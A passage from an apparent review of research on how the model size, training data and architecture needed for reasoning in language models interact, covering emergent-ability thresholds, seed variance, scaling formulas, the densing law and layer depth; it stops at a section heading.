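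A better test is to score the same outputs in two ways, which is possible with BIG-Bench's outputs from Google's LaMDA models. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with network size. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They warn that with about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, some curves will jump by chance. (The product is 88,000 combinations, not the million that the paper gives.) As they acknowledge, none of this rules out emergent abilities.

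### When the whole answer counts

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts much of this but rejects the word "mirage". In his reply on the blog Windows on Theory, *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), he compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Someone who needs to get over the hurdle cares about the chance of clearing it. Barak argues that reasoning is similar because a long chain of thought has many sub-tasks, and failing one can ruin the rest. Researchers also don't always know how to break a hard task into predictable parts before a model has solved it, so they may not be able to tell which tasks a larger model will solve, even with an exact forecast of its loss.

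Jason Wei makes a similar point in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, using the sum 15 + 23. He argues that the user wants 38, and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He grants that a smooth score would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the strict score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they can.

These replies do not refute the arithmetic of Schaeffer and colleagues, but they change what a threshold means. A threshold may be real for a user and still depend on the length of the task as much as on the model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows this in an experiment with models of different sizes. Each model received a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In every turn it saw one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside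 knowledge.

Among Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. The larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns, though even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15. On the same task, a graph of first-turn accuracy would therefore be nearly flat from 8 billion parameters upwards, even though accuracy after ten turns would clearly improve with size.

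Real errors do not follow the table above exactly. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in a model's history and found that the model then made more mistakes, so accuracy per step falls as errors accumulate. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on repetitive tasks, whole-sequence accuracy is nearly perfect for short sequences but collapses faster as they get longer than it would if errors were independent.

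Models can also complete long chains more often than their accuracy on single operations predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked operations on simulated web services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of the single operations, which predicts about 35% for a chain of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because the grading of a chain does not check every intermediate operation, and because a model that copes with the early operations in one environment tends to cope with the later ones too. Multiplying step accuracies therefore shows how a threshold can arise but predicts its location poorly.

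### Jumps that remain under a continuous score

The weakest premise in the argument is that accuracy per token improves smoothly on the task being tested. Scaling laws describe the average loss over large amounts of text, which can change smoothly even when its parts change abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves mention a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that networks learn language as many separate sub-skills. If each sub-skill appeared suddenly, but at a different network size, the average over thousands of them could still look smooth.

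The loss on a single task sometimes has a kink. Wei points to a large one on a BIG-Bench task that asks for transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet. On some other tasks, partial-credit metrics rise sharply at the same model size as strict ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) likewise reports that a tipping point on MMLU still appears under two continuous metrics.

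Tasks with a one-token answer are a useful test because scoring them does not require multiplying probabilities across tokens. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at many points in training. In one task, the model sees a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to give the next number. The probability of the right number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive copies. This shows that a model can acquire a skill abruptly whatever the scoring, but it does not establish a parameter threshold for reasoning, because the jump occurred over training time at a fixed model size and on a much simpler task than a word problem.

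Such jumps may also be uncommon on ordinary tests. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes sudden switches in behaviour during pretraining that persist when the score is a difference of probabilities. The switches appeared only on specially designed tests, and performance was stable on ten common datasets, including math word problems.

### Two hundred training runs at one size

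Nearly all published curves are based on one trained model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds, and their runs at a given size differed only in the seed, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

In the main experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The models wrote the digits in reverse order and had markers to help align positions, because earlier work had found that this makes longer sums possible. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size and varied width and depth separately.

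At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that failed on almost all the long sums and another that solved a large share. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, but the share of models that got more than 20% right rose gradually, and the average accuracy of those models mostly did too. With one model per size, some seeds gave a smooth curve and others a sudden jump, even with the same data and settings.

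The models in these experiments did need a minimum size, but it was smaller than a single run would suggest. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, which Zhao and colleagues call the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger. In a similar counting task, single-layer models, however wide, never handled sequences longer than those in training.

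On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then recovered as the models became wider at a fixed depth. The successful runs kept improving with width, so the dip came from a lower chance that a run would succeed. Anyone with a single run at each width could have concluded that wider models were worse at counting.

The two groups did not come from exact-match scoring. The results still clustered when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

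### The same pattern in Qwen2.5

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and randomised only the final attention layer and the output head. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU-style questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which means they failed to produce a valid option. At 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Beyond 20%, every run scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models already reached that level at 10%, so comparing one small and one large model at 10% could show a large jump or hardly any difference, depending on the small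 model's seed.

The loss on MMLU also split into groups at 10%, a pattern that a single group would produce with a probability below 0.001. It showed clusters among the low scorers that were not visible in the accuracy scores. The training loss formed one smooth group, so an ordinary training curve would not have shown which runs had failed.

This experiment provides less evidence about reasoning than the benchmark's name suggests, since the results mainly separated models that had relearned the multiple-choice format from those that hadn't. The comparison of sizes is also imperfect, because the larger model went through its data five times and the smaller one twice.

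Baherwani and colleagues trained Pythia models from fully random starting weights, with ten runs at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

For models of a billion parameters or more, the effect of the seed depends on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports strong variation in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the training data came in the same order. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs at 3 billion parameters differed by 0.5 points on an average of several benchmarks, but by 1.6 points on one grammar test. An average over many tasks can evidently vary less between runs than the score for a single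 ability, and claims about thresholds usually concern a single ability.

### Reading a curve with one model per size

A made-up example shows how such a curve can mislead. Suppose that a model either has a skill after training or lacks it, and that the chance of acquiring it is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four increasing sizes. A researcher trains one model at each size. The threshold will appear at the second size with a probability of 24%, at the third with 36% and at the fourth with 15%. In another 21% of cases, a larger model will lack the skill although a smaller one has it. The graph will therefore show a clean step about 75% of the time, even though the chance of acquiring the skill rises gradually across the four sizes.

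Irregularities in published results could have the same cause. Hsiao and Dutta's two fine-tuned SmolLM2 models, which scored 42% and 0% on proof by contradiction, seem to belong to two such groups, although they also started from different weights.

Before anyone reads a threshold from a plot, it should pass five checks:

- Each size needs several training runs. If a quarter of all runs fail at some size, three runs will include no failure 42% of the time, and ten runs 6% of the time.
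- A continuous score should accompany the strict one, for instance the probability of the correct answer or the accuracy of each step. If only the strict score jumps, the threshold will probably move when the problems get longer or shorter.
- The plot needs a chance baseline and a test large enough to distinguish low scores from it. With 300 problems instead of 30, the weakest model in the 20-step example would score zero only 3% of the time.
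- The sizes must be much closer together than those of the PaLM models, which grew about eightfold at each step.
- All the models need the same training recipe, including the data, the number of tokens and the prompts used in testing.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, such as separating easy problems from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them.

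The addition experiment of Zhao and colleagues meets all five conditions, but its models are tiny and do nothing except add. The Gemma 3 curves are for full language models from one family and have a known chance level, but they cover only four sizes, with one model at each. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis that pooled models from many developers, with 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. That counts against a universal threshold, but pooling would hide sharp thresholds if they occurred at a different size in each family.

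## How training and data move the size at which reasoning appears

Models can start to solve reasoning problems at a smaller parameter count when developers train them on more or better text, and that count fell substantially between 2023 and 2024. The standard formula for pretraining loss still implies a minimum size for any given level of performance, but that minimum depends on the data and the task. A small model can also partly compensate for its size by writing longer answers or trying several times.

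### A threshold in loss

Pretraining loss is a better predictor than model size of when a model starts to score above chance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were each trained on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 datasets.

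On eight datasets, which cover trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, MMLU, GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. All three models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, followed the same curve of score against loss.

The remaining 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. None of them scored clearly above chance on the four harder datasets, including a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens. The 6-billion-parameter model with a training run of 3 trillion tokens did score clearly above chance. Parameter count cannot explain the difference, because the two models have the same number of layers and the same width.

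Du and colleagues therefore propose to define an emergent ability by loss: models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition also explains why thresholds in size appear on published graphs. If every model reads the same number of tokens, the loss follows

loss = L<sub>∞</sub> + (N₀ / N)<sup>α</sup>

where N is the parameter count, L<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that much text, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. A threshold η in the loss then corresponds to a threshold in size:

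N = N₀ / (η − L<sub>∞</sub>)<sup>1/α</sup>

More training text lowers L<sub>∞</sub>. That widens the gap in the denominator and moves the threshold to a smaller model.

Loss does not explain the ability, though, because it is an average over all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with arithmetic. Du and colleagues suggest that a model may already have learned some patterns, such as addition, while it still predicts the rest of the text poorly. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their text and tokenizer, since losses from different training data are not comparable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites several studies in which accuracy on a task levelled off while the loss continued to improve.

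### How many tokens replace a parameter

The loss formula behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model gives a rough idea of how much extra text a smaller model needs. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 training runs:

loss = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from a small model, and the third is the added loss from too little training text.

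The paper's printed values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters has a size penalty of 0.354. To reach a loss of 2.2, its data penalty must fall to 0.156, which takes about 1.6 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters has a size penalty of 0.183, so its data penalty can be as high as 0.327, which takes about 0.12 trillion tokens. The smaller model needs 14 times as much text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the smaller model also needs about twice as much computation.

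This is only an illustration. DeepMind's training text was not that of Du and colleagues, and a loss of 2.2 does not mark the same level of skill in both. The constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the printed formula fits them badly. Rounding accounts for much of the error. The software that fitted the constants had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The answer for the small model changes drastically with the set of constants:

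| Constants | Tokens needed by a 1-billion model | Tokens needed by a 7-billion model | Size below which a loss of 2.2 is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.6 trillion | 0.12 trillion | 0.34 billion |
| Original, before rounding | 1.3 trillion | 0.08 trillion | 0.37 billion |
| New fit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 26 trillion | 0.095 trillion | 0.82 billion |

In the new fit, the 1-billion-parameter model would need more than the 18 trillion tokens used for Qwen2.5. Its size penalty leaves a margin of 0.026 for the data penalty. The standard error of E is 0.03, which is larger than that margin, so we cannot tell from these data whether a model of that size would reach 2.2 at all.

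The last column follows because extra text does not change the size penalty in this formula. Every loss therefore has a minimum model size that no amount of data can lower. But better architecture, cleaner text or a different tokenizer would change the formula's constants and therefore the minimum.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, estimated how quickly the size needed for a given score was shrinking. They compared 29 open base models with a series of reference models. For each model they calculated how many parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, and they defined density as

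density = parameters the reference model would need / actual parameters

Xiao and colleagues convert a model's test score into the size of a reference model that would get the same score after training on 1 trillion tokens. They first trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a curve for how the loss on worked-out test answers falls with size and training tokens. Models this small mostly score at chance, so the team used stronger models to fit a second, S-shaped curve from loss to score. To convert a score, they use the second curve to find the corresponding loss, then the first to find the model size that gives that loss at 1 trillion tokens. The scores came from a set of difficult logic tasks, a mathematics test, two programming tests and MMLU.

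Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, have densities below 0.1, so a Llama model with 7 billion parameters scores no better than a reference model with 0.7 billion. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reach about 3, so the 4-billion-parameter MiniCPM is equivalent to a reference model with about 12 billion. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM model from February 2024 that matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier.

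Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase to more and better training data. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. The reference size is calculated for 1 trillion training tokens, so part of the gain in density comes from using more tokens in place of parameters, a tradeoff the Chinchilla formula describes. That part of the gain does not require any new way of reasoning with fewer weights.

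The trend is also a poor basis for forecasts. A doubling every 3.3 months would cut the required size about 150-fold in two years, from 7 billion parameters to 45 million. The 2024 fit includes no models that small with scores that high. It tracks the record-holding models and extrapolates a curve from reference models below 1 billion parameters to scores that correspond to 10 billion or more.

Some of the increase may come from test questions that got into the training data. A small model that can solve 10% of a test and has memorised the answers to another third would score about 40% and seem well past the threshold. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models partly because the examples used to tune them can resemble the test questions. They acknowledge that many developers now put such examples into pretraining as well, and they leave the problem unsolved.

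Contamination can distort a comparison between sizes even if all the models were trained on the same leaked questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites earlier research showing that larger models memorise more of their training data. Accuracy could therefore rise with size partly because larger models remember more of the test. Problems newly generated by a program, like those in PrOntoQA, largely avoid this.

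### Facts need parameters more than code does

For obscure facts, the required size does not seem to have fallen. Li wrote 1,400 questions that a model can answer only if it has stored the answer, such as when a little-known institution was founded or which field a rarely cited computer scientist works in. Across 100 open models with known release dates, the share of correct answers rose by 0.13 percentage points a month after controlling for size. The 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true change may be zero. Under the densing law, the rise would have been about 1.29 points a month.

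An isolated fact takes up a roughly fixed amount of a model's storage. Specifying one year out of about 500, for example, takes roughly 9 bits. Earlier estimates put the storage capacity of language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so storing the year takes about two to five parameters. Better training cannot reduce that number much, because the year cannot be inferred from anything else the model has learned.

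Li concludes that reasoning, but not factual knowledge, can be compressed into fewer parameters. The measurements support only the claim about factual knowledge, since the questions do not test reasoning. The claim about reasoning relies on the densing law, which was not tested purely on reasoning. Xiao and colleagues describe MMLU as knowledge-intensive, yet density on MMLU alone rose as fast as density overall. MMLU mostly tests textbook knowledge, which training text repeats many times. Such knowledge probably behaves differently from a founding date that appears on a handful of web pages.

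Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, compared knowledge and reasoning within a single training setup. For each of nine computing budgets, they trained models of different sizes, using less text for the larger ones to stay within the budget. The models ranged from 40 million to 8 billion parameters. At each budget, they looked for the size with the lowest loss on the correct answers to knowledge questions and the size with the lowest loss on programming tasks. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning, which is harder to define.

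The best models for knowledge questions were larger than the usual rule for splitting a compute budget between parameters and training text would give, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more text. The training data could have caused this, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. At the smallest budget, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from 11% to more than 80%, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. Increasing the share of either kind raised the best model size for the matching skill. At equal shares, the best model for knowledge still had more parameters than the best model for code. The best sizes for the two skills were the same only when the data contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

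The differences are moderate. Developers normally choose a model's size by its loss on a sample of held-out text. Roberts and colleagues found that samples of web pages behaved like the knowledge questions, while a sample of code behaved like the programming tasks. The choice of sample changed the recommended size by more than 30% at the smallest budget, and by almost 50% for some training mixtures. At the three largest budgets, it still changed the size by more than 10%. By comparison, density differs about 30-fold between the first Llama models and the best models of 2024.

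Models above or below the best size for a given budget perform only slightly worse, so that size is not a threshold either. Code is also an imperfect proxy for reasoning. Tests that cover many programming languages seemed to favour larger models than tests in Python alone, perhaps because the rarer languages have to be memorised. Still, the results suggest that extra training text helps a small model more with reasoning than with knowledge. If so, a test such as AIME, where some failures come from the model not knowing a theorem, would still favour large models even after small models can do the reasoning.

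### The smallest model that can combine facts

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, looked for the smallest model that can draw conclusions from a given set of facts. They trained models only on triples, each made up of two entities and the relation between them, such as "A is the father of B". They then tested the models on facts that were missing from the training data but followed from it. For example, if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. The models had to choose from ten options without a chain of thought, which is why the paper calls the reasoning implicit.

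A set of such triples forms a knowledge graph, in which entities are points and relations are labelled links. Wang and colleagues first used a real graph, FB15K-237, which has 14,505 entities and 310,116 triples. They tried it both as ordinary sentences and with a random number replacing every name, so that the wording provided no clues. The numbered version produced much cleaner results, and they used it for the rest of the work. They then generated artificial graphs from rules that combine two to four relations, and trained models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters on them.

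Larger models always fitted the training triples better. After long training, the loss on the deducible facts fell with size up to a point and then rose, because the larger models had overfitted. A large model could match a smaller one if training stopped early enough, but not beat it. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded the smallest size that achieved the best test loss. This size fell at first with longer training, then settled at a value that depended on the graph. More triples, entities or relation types raised that value, while the number of rules made little difference.

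They explain the variation with a quantity they call graph search entropy. It measures how unpredictable a random walk through the graph is:

H = N<sub>e</sub> × (log₂ λ + H<sub>r</sub>)

N<sub>e</sub> is the number of entities. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are connected, and is roughly the number of ways to continue from a typical entity. The logarithm of λ gives the uncertainty, in bits, about the next entity. H<sub>r</sub> is the average uncertainty about the type of the next relation.

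In the experiments, each additional bit of graph search entropy raised the smallest sufficient size by about 124 parameters. For example, in a hypothetical graph with 10,000 entities, a λ of 16 and 2 bits of uncertainty about the relation, each entity contributes log₂ 16 + 2 = 6 bits. The total is 60,000 bits, which corresponds to about 7.4 million parameters. A linear fit accounts for 85% of the variation between the artificial graphs, and FB15K-237, which was not used in the fit, fell close to the line.

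Equivalently, one parameter supports about 0.008 bits of graph search entropy, 250 times less than the 2 bits per parameter that earlier work found for storing facts. Wang and colleagues think that reasoning over facts is much harder than memorising them, but they also point out that the two figures measure different things. The storage figure counts the information in the process that generated the facts, while graph search entropy describes a walk through a finished graph, so the factor of 250 does not show how many more parameters reasoning itself requires.

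The figure of 124 parameters per bit does not give the right size for an ordinary language model, and Wang and colleagues say that their results do not carry over directly. Names in ordinary text carry information, so a model that knows several French cities can guess a good deal about another one, while a random number allows no such guess. For this reason they expect ordinary text to need at most as many parameters as their formula gives. Repetition also differs. With 10,000 training steps of 1,024 examples each, a model sees each of 100,000 triples about a hundred times, whereas 93% of the documents used by Du and colleagues appeared only once. To measure the entropy of a real training set, someone would first have to extract its knowledge graph. The models in this experiment also could not write out intermediate steps.

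### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Distilling base models, often after deleting part of the larger network, has usually produced models less dense than the original. Among the compressed models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from, while the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 were less dense. They suspect that the less dense models were not trained for long enough.

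Developers of reasoning models use another form of distillation, in which they fine-tune a small model on a larger model's solutions. The densing law leaves this out because it covers only base models. DeepSeek made its 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this way, using solutions from the much larger R1. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, the small model did well on MATH500 but far worse on AIME, so the size a model needs after distillation still depends heavily on the test.

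Reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, so it is harder to apply to very weak models. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem and makes four attempts, at least one succeeds 59% of the time. With a 1% chance, that falls to 4%, or 15% with sixteen attempts. Easier problems would also help, as would first fine-tuning the model on written solutions, which it can imitate even when it cannot yet solve anything.

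The size at which reinforcement learning starts to work therefore depends on the earlier training. A base model whose loss is above the threshold found by Du and colleagues solves almost no GSM8K problems, so reinforcement learning would have very few correct answers to reward. A model whose loss is well below the threshold may need only a tiny change to its weights, as in the experiment with 13 trained numbers.

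### Longer answers in place of parameters

A small model can also use more computation when it answers. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model write 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem. A second trained model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. The two models together slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain that Cobbe and colleagues compared to a 30-fold increase in model size.

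The cost of such an exchange can be estimated from a formula that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use for the arithmetic needed to process one token:

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × width × context length

For short texts the first term dominates, so five attempts by a 1.5-billion model cost about as much as one attempt of the same length by a 7-billion model. If the small model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, at least one of five independent attempts will be right 83% of the time, and the larger model would need 83% accuracy to do as well for the same money. If the small model succeeds in only 1% of attempts, five attempts raise its chance to just 5%. Repeated sampling therefore helps models already some way past the threshold but does little for those below it.

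Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer. A program can do this for a proof in a formal language or for code with good tests. Otherwise, the usual method is to choose the most common answer, which works only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one.

The alternative is one long chain of thought. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second term of the formula equals the first only at a context of about 65,000 tokens. Below that, the compute needed for a chain grows little faster than its length. A longer chain gives the model more chances to make a mistake, but it helps when it replaces one difficult step with several easy ones, or when the model uses the extra text to check and correct earlier steps.

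Ellis-Mohr and colleagues have a mathematical theory of this trade-off, in which a model answers by moving at random through a network of skills it has learned. In the theory, a chain of thought can steeply raise accuracy on a task where adding parameters has stopped helping. The best method depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability, so there is no single rate at which extra tokens replace parameters. The theory is plausible because it reproduces several patterns that other researchers had already observed, but it does not provide measured rates for particular models.

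Xiao and colleagues suggest that future work calculate density from the computation a model uses to answer, instead of its parameter count. This would put a small model that writes 20,000 tokens and a large one that writes 500 on the same scale. It would also cover models that run the same layers several times for each token. This measure works less well for knowledge, because extra steps cannot recover an isolated fact, such as a founding date, that the model never stored.

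## Depth, width, experts and repeated layers

Extra parameters can go into more layers, wider layers or more experts, and these additions do not help reasoning equally. In small controlled experiments, more layers helped most when a problem required several dependent steps, while more experts mainly helped models store facts. Running the same layers several times also improved reasoning, although it adds no parameters. These comparisons are the coarsest form of attribution because they can link a gain to a type of parameter but not to particular weights.

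### Why dependent lookups need successive layers

Some questions need one fact to find the next. Suppose a model has learned that Jennifer's instructor is Robert, Robert's teacher is Lisa, and Lisa's advisor is Emil. It is asked for the advisor of the teacher of Jennifer's instructor, and its next token has to be the answer. The question contains "Jennifer" and "instructor", so an early layer can find Robert. Robert's name is not in the question, so a later layer has to find Lisa, and one after that has to find Emil. Each layer has only an attention step and a feed-forward step, which leaves little room for several lookups in a row.

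Researchers call this a k-hop question, where k is the number of lookups. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on such questions about invented people. The larger of their two datasets has 500 people in five levels and 20 relations, each linking a person to someone in the level above. Its 16 million possible four-hop questions draw on 8,000 facts. The researchers trained the models on all the single facts and a random sample of the questions, then tested them on other questions, so that a model that had only memorised whole answers would fail.

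Yao and colleagues' standard model had the shape of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, and started from random weights. With enough training examples, it answered questions with two, three and four lookups almost perfectly. To find out how, they replaced the vector at one layer with the vector from a question in which one person in the chain was different. Changing the first person affected the answer most at the first layer, and changing the second affected it mainly at the second and third layers. People later in the chain mattered at later layers, so the model did look people up in order.

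They then trained models with two to five layers on the smaller dataset, where guessing gives about 2%:

| Lookups in the question | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

To pass 90%, the models needed one layer more than the number of lookups, though Yao and colleagues call these runs preliminary. Each extra layer also adds about 7 million parameters, so the table alone cannot separate the effect of depth from that of size. Their results with larger models suggest that size was not the main factor, because further parameters made little difference once a model had enough layers. Versions with up to 770 million parameters needed about as many training questions as the 12-layer model. For four lookups, all three sizes scored 11% or less with 40,000 training questions and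 96% or more with 80,000.

The amount of training data mattered far more. On the larger dataset, 20,000 questions were enough for two lookups, but three lookups required 200,000 and four required 2 million. The threshold was very steep even with the parameter count fixed: accuracy on four lookups rose from 6.3% with 1 million questions to 100% with 2 million.

The number of possible combinations seems to be the cause. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four lookups as well. Starting with two lookups and adding longer questions in stages also helped. Training then took 100,000 four-lookup questions and 132,000 easier ones, instead of 2 million four-lookup questions. Mixing the easy and hard questions from the start helped much less.

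Yao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on depth:

number of layers ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

Here p is the number of bits per value, d is the width and H is the number of attention heads in each layer. The proof is a counting argument that assumes attention does not depend on which person the question names. Information about the chain of relations reaches the later tokens only through the vectors that attention passes to them, and a model with few layers has too few of these vectors to distinguish all possible chains.

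This limit is very weak in practice. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so a single layer would satisfy the formula for any shorter chain. The theorem shows that a model of fixed size cannot handle arbitrarily long chains in the worst case. It does not explain the experimental result that four lookups took five layers.

### The same parameters in fewer or more layers

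A fair test of depth keeps the parameter count fixed, so a model with fewer layers gets wider ones. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers on small models trained on artificial data, runs this test on school math problems written by a program. The models wrote out their solutions step by step, and some tests used problems that needed more operations than any in the training data.

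The experiment used two sizes of GPT-2-style model. Leaving out embeddings, their shapes imply about 80 to 90 million parameters for the smaller size and about 170 million for the larger. Accuracy is the average over 26 sets of test problems:

| Layers | Smaller size: width | Accuracy | Larger size: width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2% | 1,920 | 68.6% |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 1,344 | 91.3% |
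| 12 | 768 | 91.9% | 1,088 | 92.1% |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5% | 960 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 832 | 94.7% |

Dividing the same number of parameters among eight layers instead of four raised accuracy by 18 points at the smaller size and by 23 at the larger. Doubling the parameter count at a fixed depth never raised accuracy by more than 2.5 points, and lowered it in the four-layer models. Most of the benefit of added depth came from going from four layers to eight. Differences of a point or two among the deeper models could easily be due to chance.

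The gap was larger on harder problems. On one set that resembled the training problems, the widest four-layer model scored 97%, while the 20-layer model, with fewer than half as many parameters, scored 100%. On related problems with 32 operations, more than any training problem required, the four-layer model scored 27% and the 20-layer model scored 87%.

### What written steps change

A written chain of thought should reduce the need for depth, because every new token passes through all the layers again. If a model writes that Jennifer's instructor is Robert, the next lookup can start from the first layer with Robert's name already in the text. A model deep enough for one lookup could therefore, in principle, complete a chain of any length, although errors would still accumulate and lower accuracy on long tasks.

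The models in *Physics of Language Models* wrote out their steps but still needed depth, because a solver also has to decide which steps to write. Suppose a problem gives X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution calculates X and then Y, and ignores E. To choose X as the first step, the model has to work backwards from Y before it writes anything.

The researchers checked for this silent planning by training simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal vectors whether a quantity was needed for the answer. Classifiers on early layers did well for quantities directly connected to the question, but only those on deeper layers were accurate for quantities several steps away. The researchers expect that models would need less depth if the training solutions also spelled out the backward planning, which textbook solutions usually leave out. They caution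 against equating one reasoning step with one layer, since a layer may be able to perform more than one step with some loss of accuracy.

### Depth in larger models

At around a billion parameters, there is less evidence, but it also favors depth. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two models with 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters each, one with 36 layers and the other with 9 wider ones. The deeper model was consistently better, though the comparison does not show at what depth the benefit stops. The deeper model also needs about twice as much memory for intermediate results during training, because it has four times as many layers at half the width.

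Much deeper models are hard to train, and extra layers evidently help only if training can make use of them. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model with 512-layer models, all with 3 billion parameters, and describes KEEL, a modified layer design that keeps training stable at that depth. The wide model reached a lower training loss, but the deep model with KEEL did better on GSM8K and MMLU. A deep model with the standard design did worse than the wide one.

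Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, measure loss and reach the opposite conclusion. Across 30 models with 17 million to 7 billion parameters, they estimate that width should grow much faster than depth. Ten times as much training computation would call for 2.2 times the width but only 1.3 times as many layers. Their 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than their 32-layer model with 6.86 billion, a difference that lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 11%.

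These findings can all be true because loss is an average over text, most of which needs no long chain of steps. *Physics of Language Models* gives this as a reason why earlier scaling studies found that shape hardly mattered. Instability may also have held back the 64-layer model. A loss value that predicts reasoning scores for one architecture may therefore not predict them for another. Du and colleagues found a common loss threshold across models that all had the same basic architecture.

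### Experts add stored facts more than reasoning

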